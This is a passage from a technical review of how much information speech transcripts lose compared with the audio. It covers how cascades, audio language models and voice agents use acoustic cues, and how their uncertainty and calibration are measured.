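Like the constant scorer's 0.80, this score is calibrated overall, but it is 0.19 too low for the studio and 0.20 too high for the slurred speech. The extra Brier loss of 0.025 equals the variance of the three chances. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove the general result: when cases with different true chances get the same score, the extra loss is the variance of the true chances among cases with the same score, averaged over all scores. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls this the grouping loss.

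Recalibration cannot remove the grouping loss, because any correction to 0.797 gives all three recordings the same new score. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado conclude that only a score that retains more information can reduce this loss.

### The data processing inequality

The same argument works for any question about a recording. Let A be the recording, T the transcript and Y the answer, for example whether the transcript is right or whether the speaker is angry. The mutual information I(A;Y) is the average number of bits by which the recording reduces uncertainty about the answer. The data processing inequality states that processing the recording cannot increase this number:

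I(T;Y) ≤ I(A;Y)

The inequality still applies to a better language model. Its training may help it interpret the words more skilfully, but its training data contains nothing about the noise in this particular call.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* calls the difference, I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), the acoustic surplus. If the recogniser is deterministic, meaning that it always writes the same text for the same recording, the surplus equals I(A;Y|T), the information that the recording adds for someone who already has the transcript. The uncertainty that remains after reading the transcript then splits into two parts:

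H(Y|T) = H(Y|A) + I(A;Y|T)

In the three-recordings example, Y is whether the transcript is right, and the uncertainty about Y is 0.73 bits. A person who has only the text sees about one error in five, with no pattern in when errors occur. All 0.73 bits are aleatoric for that person, because nothing in the text would reduce them. With the recording, the person could hear the telephone line or the slurring, which accounts for 0.14 bits, and only 0.59 bits would remain.

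The first premise has exceptions. When Whisper decodes a doubtful segment again with more randomness, the recording no longer fully determines the transcript, and whether the text is right depends partly on which version the software happened to produce. The fair comparison is then between the transcript alone and the transcript together with the recording, and adding the recording still cannot reduce the information available. A nurse's correction of the transcript from memory is a more serious exception, because the corrected text may contain information that the recording never had.

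### When bad audio leaves traces in the text

The argument does not show how much information is lost. Suppose a recogniser transcribes 80 of 100 noisy recordings correctly. If the 20 wrong transcripts are all obvious nonsense, a reader can discard them, and every remaining transcript is correct, as it would be without noise. If ten of the wrong transcripts look plausible, 80 of the 90 plausible transcripts are correct, or 89%. If all 20 look plausible, only 80% are correct. Once someone has read the transcript, knowing about the noise helps only to the extent that errors look plausible.

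In *Automatic Quality Estimation for ASR System Combination*, Jalalvand, Negri and colleagues (2017) predicted the quality of transcripts from 75 features. Some came from the words, such as their probability under a language model and the number of other words that sound the same. Others required the audio, such as the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) and the length of silences. A mixed group, which included the number of hesitations, used both the audio and the transcript.

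They used the predictions to improve ROVER, a procedure that aligns several transcripts and takes a majority vote on each word. ROVER's result depends on which transcript comes first, so they put the one with the best predicted quality first. On sentences recorded in buses, cafés and streets, this lowered the word error rate (WER) by 7.3 percentage points compared with a random order. The gain came from all the features together, so it does not show how much the text features contributed.

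*A Reference-less Quality Metric for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023) describes NoRefER, a measure that uses only the text. Its developers transcribed recordings with six sizes of Whisper and trained a language model to rank the better transcript of each pair higher. The model can learn which wording is typical of weaker recognisers. But if a noisy recording and a clean one produce the same sentence, NoRefER gives both the same score.

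### Correcting a transcript from several alternatives

A recogniser's list of its best candidate transcripts contains more evidence of noise in the recording than the top candidate alone. The candidates for the nurse's sentence might differ only in spelling if the recording is clear, while a noisy one might produce "take fifty milligrams" and "they fifteen millilitres". *Large Language Models are Efficient Learners of Noise-Robust Speech Recognition* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases a correction method on the observation that more noise makes the candidates more varied.

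Researchers collected 113,000 examples, each with five candidate transcripts from Whisper and the correct one, and trained large language models to produce the correct transcript from the five candidates. This training helped, but the gains were limited in most noisy conditions. The researchers then measured how much the candidates differed, both in the meaning of the whole sentence and token by token, and gave the language model this measurement as an extra input, after which the word error rate fell by up to 53.9%.

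The method used audio as well as text during training, when Hu and colleagues adjusted the measurement to carry as much information as possible about the noise in the audio. Adding a description of the audio directly had worked less well, which they attribute to the difference between sound and text representations. So a text-based input can be more useful in practice than an audio-based one, even though it cannot contain more information.

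The variety among a recogniser's candidate transcripts does not reliably show how clear the recording was. A clear recording of "Smith" can produce "Smyth" as an alternative, and in heavy noise a recogniser may offer little variety because it puts nearly all its probability on one wrong transcript. Most cascades keep only the top transcript and discard the other candidates.

### Fluent recognisers can erase the traces

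A recogniser with strong language knowledge tends to write normal sentences even when the speech was not normal. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) lists cases in which a recogniser's output matched the text Dutch children were given to read, although they had misread it. One child said a stray "w" before "wenkt" (beckons), and the recogniser left it out. Another recording broke off before the end of "blazen" (to blow), and the recogniser wrote the whole word. The best recogniser had only 14 such cases, but a reader could not find them from the text alone.

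Plausible errors are harmful in another way, because a language model that tries to correct them may change words that were right. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own drafts, once from the text alone and once with the audio as well. They counted how many error-free drafts had at least one error afterwards:

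| Material | Broken without audio | Broken with audio |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised Russian sentences on science | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical dictation | 12.8% | 2.3% |

For one medical recording, the draft transcript correctly read "loss of hair", but the text-only corrector changed it to "loss of hearing". Both phrases are normal in a medical note, so the wording gave no reason to prefer either.

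The text alone was sometimes enough to correct an error. Without audio, the model corrected the misspelled drug name "forxa" to "forxiga", while the version with audio left the error in place. But when the model corrected Whisper's transcripts instead of its own, only the version with audio repaired "see you soon", which Whisper had written for "seizure". Whisper also wrote the non-word "oxyconosol" for "oxiconazole", an antifungal. The text-only corrector changed it to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller, replacing an obvious error with a plausible and dangerous one.

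The experiment does not isolate the effect of the audio, because the instructions also differed. The text-only version had stricter instructions, including one to leave doubtful passages unchanged, so the instructions probably do not explain its extra damage. The version with audio may have ignored the draft and transcribed the recording again. Changes in spelling also counted as errors. On medical dictation, the two versions ended with almost the same WER, partly because the text-only one joined split compounds such as "post operative". Kudryavtsev and colleagues found no consistent reduction in damage with Voxtral, a model that rarely edits its drafts.

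### Estimating the error rate from text, audio or both

If text and audio contain different evidence about errors, a model that estimates WER without a reference transcript should do best with both. Ali and Renals (2020), in *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output*, tested several combinations on about 1,400 sentences from Arabic broadcasts:

| Input to the estimator | Correlation with true WER |
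|---|---|
| Audio | 0.11 |
| Audio and a phoneme recogniser's output | 0.56 |
| Audio and transcript | 0.68 |
| Audio, transcript and phonemes | 0.72 |
| All of these and the recogniser's internal scores | 0.81 |

The poor result for audio alone is consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits the information available but does not guarantee that a particular estimator will extract it. In principle, the recording determines what a deterministic recogniser will write. But to predict that from the recording, the estimator would have to reproduce the recogniser's work, and the estimator was a small network trained on about ten hours of data.

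Large pretrained networks for speech and text have since improved the estimates. *Multilingual Word Error Rate Estimation* (Chowdhury and Ali, 2023) reached a correlation of 0.75 on the same Arabic test set, using both the audio and the transcript. For English talks, *Fast Word Error Rate Estimation Using Self-Supervised Representations for Speech and Text* (Park, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reached 0.89. A score based on Whisper's own token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on how Whisper searched for the transcript. *ReFESS-QI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.775 from audio alone, compared with 0.746 for an older method that also used the transcript. That test used speech that software had separated from a mixture of sounds, where damage to the audio probably explains many of the errors.

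Estimates of word error rate may correlate strongly with the actual rate only under familiar conditions. In *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, Park, Chen and Hain (2024) trained an estimator on Whisper's transcripts of talks. The correlation was 0.88 on new transcripts from Whisper but only 0.54 to 0.67 on those from four other recognisers. Averaged over all five, it was 0.57 for meetings and 0.26 for read newspaper text. Training on correct transcripts with simulated errors, such as a word replaced by one that sounds similar, raised these averages to 0.68 and 0.36.

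None of the studies that combined audio and transcript also tested the transcript alone, so they do not show how much the audio added. An estimator that receives both may hardly use the audio. *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026) tested this for two models that rate translations of spoken sentences. Replacing the audio with a different recording lowered the models' agreement with the correct ratings by 0.3 and 1.4 percentage points, while replacing the source text lowered it by 30.6 and 17.2.

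Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Read What You Hear*, propose a score, READ, that has to use the sound. It measures how well a transcript explains the recording, using a speech synthesiser that works by predicting short units of sound one after another:

READ = sum over sound units of −log p(this unit | transcript, earlier units)

If the nurse said "fifteen" and the transcript has "fifty", the synthesiser assigns a low probability to the sound of the final "n", so the score rises there. This is the acoustic half of the calculation that older recognisers made.

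Choosing among Whisper's five best candidates by READ lowered the WER on telephone conversations from 15.0% to 11.9%. The best possible choice would have given 10.5%. On clean audiobooks the gain was small, from 2.06% to 1.91%. READ can also combine the transcripts of different recognisers, which allows a comparison with ROVER's vote on the words. For four recognisers on audiobooks with added noise, the WERs were:

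| SNR | Best single recogniser | Vote on the words | READ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 1.78% | 1.62% | 1.73% |
| 10 dB | 2.28% | 2.00% | 2.14% |
| 0 dB | 6.81% | 11.53% | 4.87% |

In mild noise, agreement between transcripts was slightly more useful than checking them against the sound. At 0 dB, voting was much worse than using the best recogniser alone, because the weaker recognisers failed but their output was still counted. Agreement between transcripts was therefore least reliable where users would most need it. However, READ compares transcripts of the same recording and does not give the probability that any of them is right.

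### Many questions need only the words

Many questions people ask about speech can be answered about as well from the transcript as from the recording. If the question is which drug the nurse prescribed, and the transcript is right, the recording adds almost nothing. Transcription errors often do not matter either, since a summary can get the topic right when several words in the transcript are wrong. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* calls a task text-sufficient when the audio adds almost no useful information to the transcript. It reports that cascades with a strong and a weak recogniser gave nearly the same answers on such tasks. *IHBench* (2026) found that voice agents did no better with audio than with text in any of 15 configurations.

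These results measure system performance. They do not directly measure how much information a recording holds beyond its transcript, because a model may fail to use some of that information. The results do show that a developer who replaces a transcript with audio should not expect better answers to every question.

In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) estimated how much more information the recording carries than the words in three tasks. They trained some classifiers on the words of single sentences and others on the sound, and estimated the remaining uncertainty from each classifier's log loss. The surplus was 0.20 bits for whether a line from a television comedy was sarcastic, 0.46 bits for which of ten emotions a podcast speaker expressed, and 0.38 bits for whether a sentence was a question. For sarcasm and emotion, the recording was more than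 ten times as informative as the words. For questions it was only 2.4 times as informative, because word order often identifies a question even without punctuation.

The estimates could be too high or too low, since a better classifier might find more information in either the words or the sound. The text classifiers used GPT-2, an old language model, and received one sentence without its context, although an earlier line in the conversation might make the sarcasm obvious. Words and delivery also carry some of the same information, as *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text* (2023) discusses, so a reader can partly guess how a sentence sounded.

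The surplus depends on the question as much as on the recording. Yadavalli and colleagues treat background noise and accent as mostly irrelevant, which is reasonable for judging whether a speaker is sarcastic. For judging whether the transcript is right, noise and accent are among the most useful information in the recording. A task can therefore be text-sufficient even though the text does not show how reliable the answer is. For example, the words "take fifteen milligrams" fully specify the dose, but they do not show whether that answer has a 99% or a 60% chance of being right.

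The audio can also add more as the transcript gets worse. *Reading Between the Waves* (2026) tested systems that divide videos into topics, a task that seems to need only the words. On transcripts with a word error rate of 38%, a text-only system scored 12.8 points lower on F1, a measure that combines missed and false boundaries, than on the original transcripts. A system that also used the audio scored 5.8 points lower.

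### What a richer transcript could restore

A recogniser could pass on more than the words while the recording is still available. *Error Correction by Paying Attention to Both Acoustic and Confidence References* (2024) describes a corrector that receives three candidate transcripts with a confidence score for every word. *Auto Review* (2025) describes a detector for phone calls that uses several candidate transcripts to predict whether the top one contains errors. Developers could also add tags for noise, the type of line or the speaker's emotion.

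The inequality still applies, because software computes the tags from the recording too. A transcript with tags can be more informative than one without, but never more informative than the recording and transcript together. How much a tag restores depends on whether it separates recordings with different chances. In the three-recordings example, a perfectly accurate tag would have these effects:

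| Tag | Best scores for studio, telephone, slurred | Remaining extra Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.797, 0.797, 0.797 | 0.0254 |
| Telephone or not | 0.795, 0.80, 0.795 | 0.0254 |
| Clear or degraded | 0.99, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.0067 |
| Slurred or not | 0.895, 0.895, 0.60 | 0.0060 |
| Calibrated confidence for each recording | 0.99, 0.80, 0.60 | 0 |

The telephone tag is accurate but almost useless here, because the chance for telephone recordings is close to the average of the other two. Marking slurred speech removes about three quarters of the extra loss, and a confidence score calibrated for each recording removes all of it. But if the recogniser is overconfident in heavy noise, as Whisper was, the scores it passes on will contain that error.

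Even a perfect confidence score would not identify the cause of the uncertainty. A score of 0.60 does not show whether the speech was slurred or a door slammed, so it does not show whether the nurse should repeat the order or see a doctor. A tag for the cause would help with that decision, but tags can also be wrong, so a tag such as "sober" needs its own confidence score.

Developers have to choose the tags before they know every question users will ask. If they record emotion as angry, happy, neutral or sad, nobody can later search the transcripts for speakers who sounded afraid. A noise level of 5 dB does not show whether the noise was a fan or a colleague saying "fifty". If a patient receives the wrong dose, an investigator can find out whether a second voice was audible only if the transcript has a tag for it or someone kept the recording.

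## Whether models that receive the audio use it to judge their own answers

An audio language model that receives the nurse's recording could lower its confidence when the line is bad or the speech is slurred, which a model that receives only the transcript cannot do. To do this, the model must use information in the sound beyond the words, and that information must affect its confidence as well as its answer. Most experiments have tested only whether the sound changes the answer.

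### Audio models and matching cascades

On a task that depends only on the words, an audio model should give the same answers as a cascade built on the same language model. Jayadev Billa's *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (February 2026) tests this prediction. Systems with different language models may give different answers because of their reasoning rather than the sound, so Billa connected Whisper to the language model inside each of three audio models: Llama-3.1-8B for Ultravox, Qwen2-7B for Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-mini for Phi-4-Multimodal.

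The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two systems sort news stories into four equally common topics and choose the same topic 95% of the time. They would agree 25% of the time by chance, so kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.95 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.93. Ultravox and its cascade had that kappa on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on whether a sentence was positive or negative. Two cascades that differed only in the size of their Whisper model reached 0.93 to 0.98.

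When Ultravox and its cascade both got a news topic wrong, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. In 81% of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the error came from the language model and better audio processing would not have helped.

Qwen2-Audio agreed less with its cascade, with a kappa between 0.54 and 0.85 on the same three tasks. But disagreeing with a cascade does not prove that a model makes good use of the sound. On detecting sarcasm in television clips, Qwen2-Audio's kappa was only 0.05, and its accuracy was barely better than a coin toss. Tone of voice should help with both sarcasm and emotion, yet most audio models did no better than a cascade:

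| System | Emotion, seven categories | Sarcasm, yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade (Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B) | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Ultravox | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9% | 68.1% |

Gemini was clearly better than the cascade at detecting sarcasm. But Google does not release Gemini's language model, so Billa could not build a cascade that used the same one. Gemini's advantage may therefore come from better reasoning about the words.

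### A transcript inside the model

The last step of a language model turns an internal vector into a score for every token. The logit lens applies this step to vectors from earlier layers, which shows what text the model would write if it stopped there. In the first half of Ultravox's layers, almost none of the resulting tokens matched the spoken words, but by the last layer 34% did. For a recording that contained "House of Commons on April 27th 1992", the lens gave "the House of Commons in July".

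Billa passed these rough internal transcripts to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, its answers agreed almost perfectly with Ultravox's (kappa 0.94). On positive and negative sentences, agreement was much lower (kappa 0.14), probably because the rough text had lost words such as "not".

To test whether the models needed this internal text, Billa removed the directions in their vectors that best predicted the words. Accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.3% on every task. Removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9% to 78.9%. The text directions clearly matter, but the result may overstate how much. A model that had lost only the words could still guess the news topic correctly one time in four, so accuracy near zero suggests that it no longer gave usable answers.

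Ultravox's last layer still contained information about loudness and, to a lesser extent, pitch. Removing both lowered its accuracy on emotion only from 40.8% to 37.7%, so the model hardly used this information.

### Losses in babble

Billa also added a babble of several voices to the three word-based tasks. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the strongest cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. The audio models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on sentiment and common-sense questions. On sentiment, Gemini 2.0 Flash went from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 points behind.

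The cascade's advantage probably comes from Whisper's varied training data. The weakness probably does not affect every system that feeds sound into a language model, since Ginjala and colleagues found that one such recogniser made fewer errors than Whisper at 0 dB.

The word-based tasks used synthetic voices, and the noise test used only two of those voices. The emotion and sarcasm clips were natural speech. The models are also old. Qwen2-Audio dates from 2024, and Google has released several generations since Gemini 2.0. The noise test measured only accuracy, so a model that lost ten points of accuracy might still have been well calibrated if its confidence fell by the same amount.

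### Words against tone of voice

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, separated words from tone more directly. Their benchmark, LISTEN, has 7,939 multiple-choice questions about a speaker's emotion. Some clips have neutral words such as "It's eleven o'clock" in an emotional voice. In others the words and the voice agree, or conflict as in sarcasm, or there are no words at all, only sounds such as laughter and sighs. The results for five audio models were:

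| Clips | Audio only | Audio and written transcript | Always choosing the most common emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral words, emotional voice | 16.5–34.9% | 15.2–41.7% | 16.9% |
| Words and voice agree | 30.7–42.4% | 36.0–43.1% | 26.5% |
| Words and voice conflict | 35.8–38.5% | 36.0–42.6% | 39.0% |
| No words | 15.7–22.7% | | 32.6% |

On clips with conflicting cues, no model that received only the audio did better than always giving the most common answer. Models tended to label these clips as ridicule or frustration, regardless of the emotion the speaker expressed.

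A model can also score well by luck if it often gives an answer that happens to be common. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated how accurate each model would be if it gave its usual mix of answers at random:

expected accuracy = sum over emotions of (share of the model's answers × share of the correct answers)

Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on the conflicting clips was 38.5%, against a baseline of 29.5%. On neutral words it was 34.0%, against a baseline of 10.9%, so the model got some information from the voice. But when the researchers added a written transcript of the same neutral words, its accuracy fell to 19.8%. The transcript contained nothing that wasn't already in the recording, yet it shifted the answers towards "neutral". With the transcript added, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 34.9% to 41.7%.

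Listeners often disagree about emotion, so perfect accuracy is not a realistic standard here. The clips averaged 3.5 seconds and came without the surrounding conversation, and actors spoke the neutral sentences. A model may do better with a longer natural recording that includes the context and the speaker's usual voice.

### The same words with a different right action

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested voice agents on 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but the sound changes what the agent should do. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected on Friday, but the agent should put the disconnection on hold if a medical monitor is beeping in the background. In another, a caller places a bet in a child's voice, and the agent should check the caller's age. Each agent chose an action from a menu, and a program scored the choice.

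A high score does not prove that an agent used the sound, because the words alone sometimes lead to the right action. Mangla's "words-only null test" therefore compares each system's score on the audio with its own score on the exact written words. It then subtracts the same difference for a cascade of Whisper and a text-only language model:

gain = (system's audio score − its text score) − (cascade's audio score − its text score)

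Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.57 with the audio and about 0.33 with the text, a difference of 0.24. The cascade's difference was 0.01, and subtracting it gives Gemini a gain of 0.23. The subtraction accounts for any change caused only by using a recogniser instead of the perfect transcript. A system passed if its gain was reliably above zero after correcting for the number of systems tested.

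In September 2026, 11 of the 23 systems that could take both kinds of input passed, including only one of the seven commercial real-time voice agents. The median score of all 28 systems on calls with an audible cue was 0.34, the same as the cascade's.

An agent can pass and still perform poorly. Voxtral Small passed with a score of only 0.23, mainly because it often took no action when it read the transcript. On a stricter count, which required an agent to act correctly on every version of a scenario, the best system succeeded in 35% of 130 scenarios.

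### What the transcript lost and what tags restored

A second person was audible in 36 calls, for example someone coaching the caller, and Whisper's transcript included that voice in only one. The transcripts reflected 2 of 13 background events. In 150 calls where the cue was the caller's delivery, hesitation or identity, none of the added fillers or repetitions appeared in the transcripts.

Noise over an important word was the exception, leaving a trace in Whisper's transcript in all seven calls of this kind. In one, a patient says "So the new tablets are bisoprolol, one each morning", but noise covers the name of the drug, so the agent should ask for it again. Loud noise over a drug name tends to produce an odd or missing word, whereas a recogniser can leave out a background voice and still write a normal sentence.

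Mangla then gave the cascade richer transcripts. Using a recogniser that kept every "um" and repetition made no difference. Adding tags for emotion and background sounds, computed by a separate program, raised the score by 0.06 (95% interval 0.00 to 0.11). The score rose much more, to 0.76, when the prompt described the voice or background sound exactly as Mangla had specified it for the recording. With that description, the cascade's text-only model scored higher than every audio model that did not have one.

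The drug-name calls come closest to testing whether a model detects that its input is unreliable. Telling Gemini 3.7 Flash about the noise raised its score by 0.90 when it had only the exact written words, but did not change the score when it had the audio, probably because it had already detected the noise. Seven calls are too few to show how reliably it does this.

### Identifying a cue and acting on it

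Each system also answered a separate multiple-choice question about what was audible in the call. The four leading systems all identified the beeping medical monitor, yet three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold. In another call, an elderly person says "I'm alright, dear" in a slurred voice. All four systems identified the slurring but recorded a routine check-in instead of requesting a welfare check.

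Mangla estimated that perfect recognition of the cues would raise these four systems' scores by 0.04, while perfect decisions would raise them by 0.28. On calls where the cue was the caller's emotion or condition, the systems gained 0.33 over the words-only test if the instructions included a rule for what to do, and nothing if they did not. The systems took the routine action in 6% of the calls where they had identified panic, gasping or similar alarm, but in 52% of those where they had identified quieter states such as confusion or slurring.

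Nearly all the speech was synthetic, and 298 of the 309 scored recordings used a single voice. Mangla worked alone and interpreted the rules that determine the right actions. Mangla also made the human recordings used as a check, and Gemini's advantage reappeared on them. An automatic judge admitted most clips, but it agreed with human listeners on only a third of the 61 clips that both checked. The pass counts come from a test planned in advance, but Mangla chose the comparisons between recognising and acting after looking at the data.

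### Spanish recordings from outside the laboratory

*ESCUCHA* (López, Ayala and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 questions about real Spanish recordings from YouTube. Of these, 158 are about people whose speech had been impaired by a stroke or by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease of the nerves that control movement.

| System | All questions | Impaired speech | Other multiple-choice questions |
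|---|---|---|---|
| Trained human listener | 90.1% | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 74.4% | 74.7% | 72.5% |
| Cascade (Whisper and Qwen3-4B) | 60.0% | 63.9% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.8% | 36.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 49.3% | 36.1% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B without audio or transcript | 41.0% | 46.2% | 41.2% |
| Random guessing | 23.1% | 25.3% | 25.7% |

The cascade beat five of the six audio models. The fairest comparison in the table is between the cascade and the same language model without any recording. These differ only in the transcript, which added 19 points. The 14-point gap between the cascade and Qwen3-Omni does not measure the value of the sound, because the cascade and the audio models contain different language models.

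Impaired speech lowered the scores of Gemini and Gemma but not those of Qwen3-Omni or the cascade. The disorders may still have caused the cascade difficulty, because the text-only model also did better on these questions, so they were easier to guess. The Gemini result has the further problem that the researchers had to leave out the longest recordings because of a size limit.

### Ways to score a model's uncertainty

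A model that uses the audio to choose an answer may still estimate poorly whether that answer is right. Two studies compared scores for estimating this, using questions about speech, music and everyday sounds. In April 2026, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (Kuan, Huang and Lee) tested three audio models. In September 2026, *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang) tested four.

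The simplest score is the probability of the first token. If the model has to begin with the letter of its chosen option, this token alone shows which option it chose.

Entropy over whole answers is a less direct measure. The score is the average of −log p(answer) over several answers sampled from the model. Longer answers get higher values, so some versions divide by length. Different wordings also raise the entropy, even when they mean the same thing. Suppose a model is asked for the nurse's dose ten times and answers "fifteen milligrams" five times and "15 mg" five times. Counted as different texts, the answers have an entropy of 1 bit, although they all give the same dose.

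Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping answers that mean the same thing. A second language model checks whether two answers imply each other, and the entropy is calculated over the resulting groups. The ten answers above form one group and have a semantic entropy of zero. If three of them had been "fifty milligrams", there would be two groups with shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the entropy would be 0.88 bits. For multiple-choice questions, the entropy can be calculated just from how often the model chooses each option, which is called discrete semantic entropy.

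In self-verification, the model receives its own answer and judges whether the audio supports it. The score is the probability it assigns to "true".

### Why the two studies favour different scores

Both studies measured AUROC, here the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty than a right one. The averages below cover Kuan and colleagues' four general benchmarks and all five of Grace and Wang's multiple-choice benchmarks:

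| Score | Kuan and colleagues | Grace and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| First-token probability | | 0.74 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.76 | |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Self-verification | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Entropy over whole answers, adjusted for length | 0.64 | |
| Entropy over whole answers | 0.62 | |

Kuan and colleagues concluded that scores based on meaning or self-verification beat those based on token probabilities. Grace and Wang found that a token probability was the best score overall. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Kuan and colleagues did not test the first token by itself. Their token scores covered whole answers, in which wording and length obscure the model's choice of answer.

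Sampling also gives only a rough estimate of probabilities that can be read directly from the first token. If a model gives its preferred option a probability of 0.9, all ten samples will agree 35% of the time. At 0.99, they will agree 90% of the time. When all ten agree on both questions, the entropy is zero for each, so the score cannot distinguish them.

The disagreement over self-verification is harder to explain. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on the same four benchmarks. Their average scores were close for discrete semantic entropy (0.78 and 0.77) but not for self-verification (0.77 and 0.60). Both had the model judge whether the audio supported the answer, so the wording of the prompt or another detail of the procedure probably matters a great deal. Even within Grace and Wang's study, self-verification scores on a single benchmark ranged from 0.27 to 0.91, depending on the model.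 The model that scored 0.27 was usually more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

That benchmark, AQUA-Bench, includes questions that cannot be answered from the recording. Kuan and colleagues also found unstable rankings on it and on a test of whether models report sounds that are not there. Audio Flamingo 3's self-verification scored 0.89 on AQUA-Bench and 0.44 on the other test. Some of this may come from the order of the options. Grace and Wang report that the same model was right 19.7% of the time when the correct answer was option E and 54.5% when it was one of the first four, so they moved the correct answer through every position and averaged the results.

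Without answer options, the first token loses its advantage because it may be only "The". Accuracy on four benchmarks fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. The best uncertainty measures were semantic entropy (AUROC 0.697) and the entropy of the answer's most uncertain token (0.694). The second takes much less compute because it needs only one answer.

### Comparing the recording with silence

A confident answer may owe nothing to the sound, as when a slammed door covered the end of the nurse's "fifteen" but the training text still favoured that dose. Grace and Wang tested scores that try to detect this by running the model a second time with silence in place of the recording. One of them, unexplained entropy, is:

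unexplained entropy = H(audio) − 0.5 × [H(silence) − H(audio)]

H is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the answer options. Suppose the model gives "fifteen" 0.9 and "fifty" 0.1 when it receives the recording, which is an entropy of 0.47 bits:

| Probabilities with silence | H(silence) | Unexplained entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The score falls in the first row because the recording made the model more certain. In the second row, the model would have been just as certain without the recording, so the score stays high.

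On average, this was no better at finding errors than the first-token probability, with an AUROC of 0.73 against 0.74. A model may answer correctly without using the recording, for example when a question is easy to guess, and the contrast then raises the uncertainty of a correct answer. A related score multiplies the probability of the chosen answer by how much the recording raised it. This was the best score for every model on SAKURA, a benchmark about animals, emotions, languages and speakers' gender, but it was much weaker than the first-token probability on most other benchmarks.

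### Removing the audio or the question

Grace and Wang also removed parts of the input to find out what the ordinary scores depend on. The answer options always remained.

| Removed | Change in accuracy | Average change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The question | −3.5 points | −0.010 |
| The audio | −17.8 points | −0.101 |

Without the audio, the models became more uncertain, and their uncertainty became a worse guide to which answers were wrong. This is good evidence that the uncertainty scores depend on the recording. Removing the question had only a small effect, but that result is less informative because the answer options often reveal what the question was. Someone choosing between "a dog barking" and "a car horn" can probably guess that the question asks which sound is in the recording.

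Without the audio, the AUROC of first-token entropy fell from about 0.74 to 0.63, so it kept more than half of its advantage over chance. A model's uncertainty also reflects how easy a question is to guess, and a text-only model could provide that part of the score.

Removing a recording is also a much more drastic change than degrading it, so a model might react to silence and still be equally confident on a clear line and a noisy one. Neither study varied noise, microphones or telephone lines while keeping the questions the same. Billa varied the noise but measured only accuracy, so these experiments do not show whether an audio model's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy when the sound gets worse.

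### From ranking to calibration

These AUROC results concern only the order of the scores, so a model that ranks its answers well may still be far too confident in all of them. Kuan and colleagues made a preliminary test of calibration in an appendix. They asked two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni whether they could answer each question, took the probability of a positive reply as the confidence, and compared it with the share of right answers among 100 samples. On MMSU, a benchmark of spoken language, the expected calibration error (ECE) was:

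| Questions | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.212 | 0.093 |
| Reasoning | 0.041 | 0.170 |

Kuan and colleagues interpret the 7B model's result to mean that it tends to overestimate its perception but judges its reasoning more accurately. The smaller model shows the opposite pattern, so this may not be a general property of audio models. Both models had their highest errors on SAKURA's emotion questions, at 0.227 and 0.181, and the confidence scores were mostly too high. The test measures how well a model predicts its success before answering, so it does not establish how well calibrated the first-token probability or semantic entropy would be.

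*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) evaluates confidence in the answers themselves, using ECE, log loss and the Brier score. It also measures coverage at risk, the largest share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate below a chosen limit. For a voice agent, coverage at risk shows how often the agent would have to ask callers to repeat themselves.

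### Acting on the uncertainty

Kuan and colleagues used an uncertainty score to decide when a model should reason before answering. If the score was above 0.25, the model described the recording and then reasoned step by step. On MMAU, a general audio benchmark, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 71% to 76% while using 41% of the tokens needed to reason about every question. On MMAR, which has harder questions, reasoning about every question lowered accuracy from 59% to 54%. Reasoning only when uncertain gave 58%, which was still no better than answering directly, because reasoning did not improve the uncertain answers overall.

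Grace and Wang gave the models their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise their answers. Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 percentage points, and by as much as 23.6 when the models had to reason first. For now, the scores seem more useful to software outside the model, which can compare them with a threshold and, for example, ask a nurse to repeat a dose.

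## Confidence estimates that take the acoustics into account

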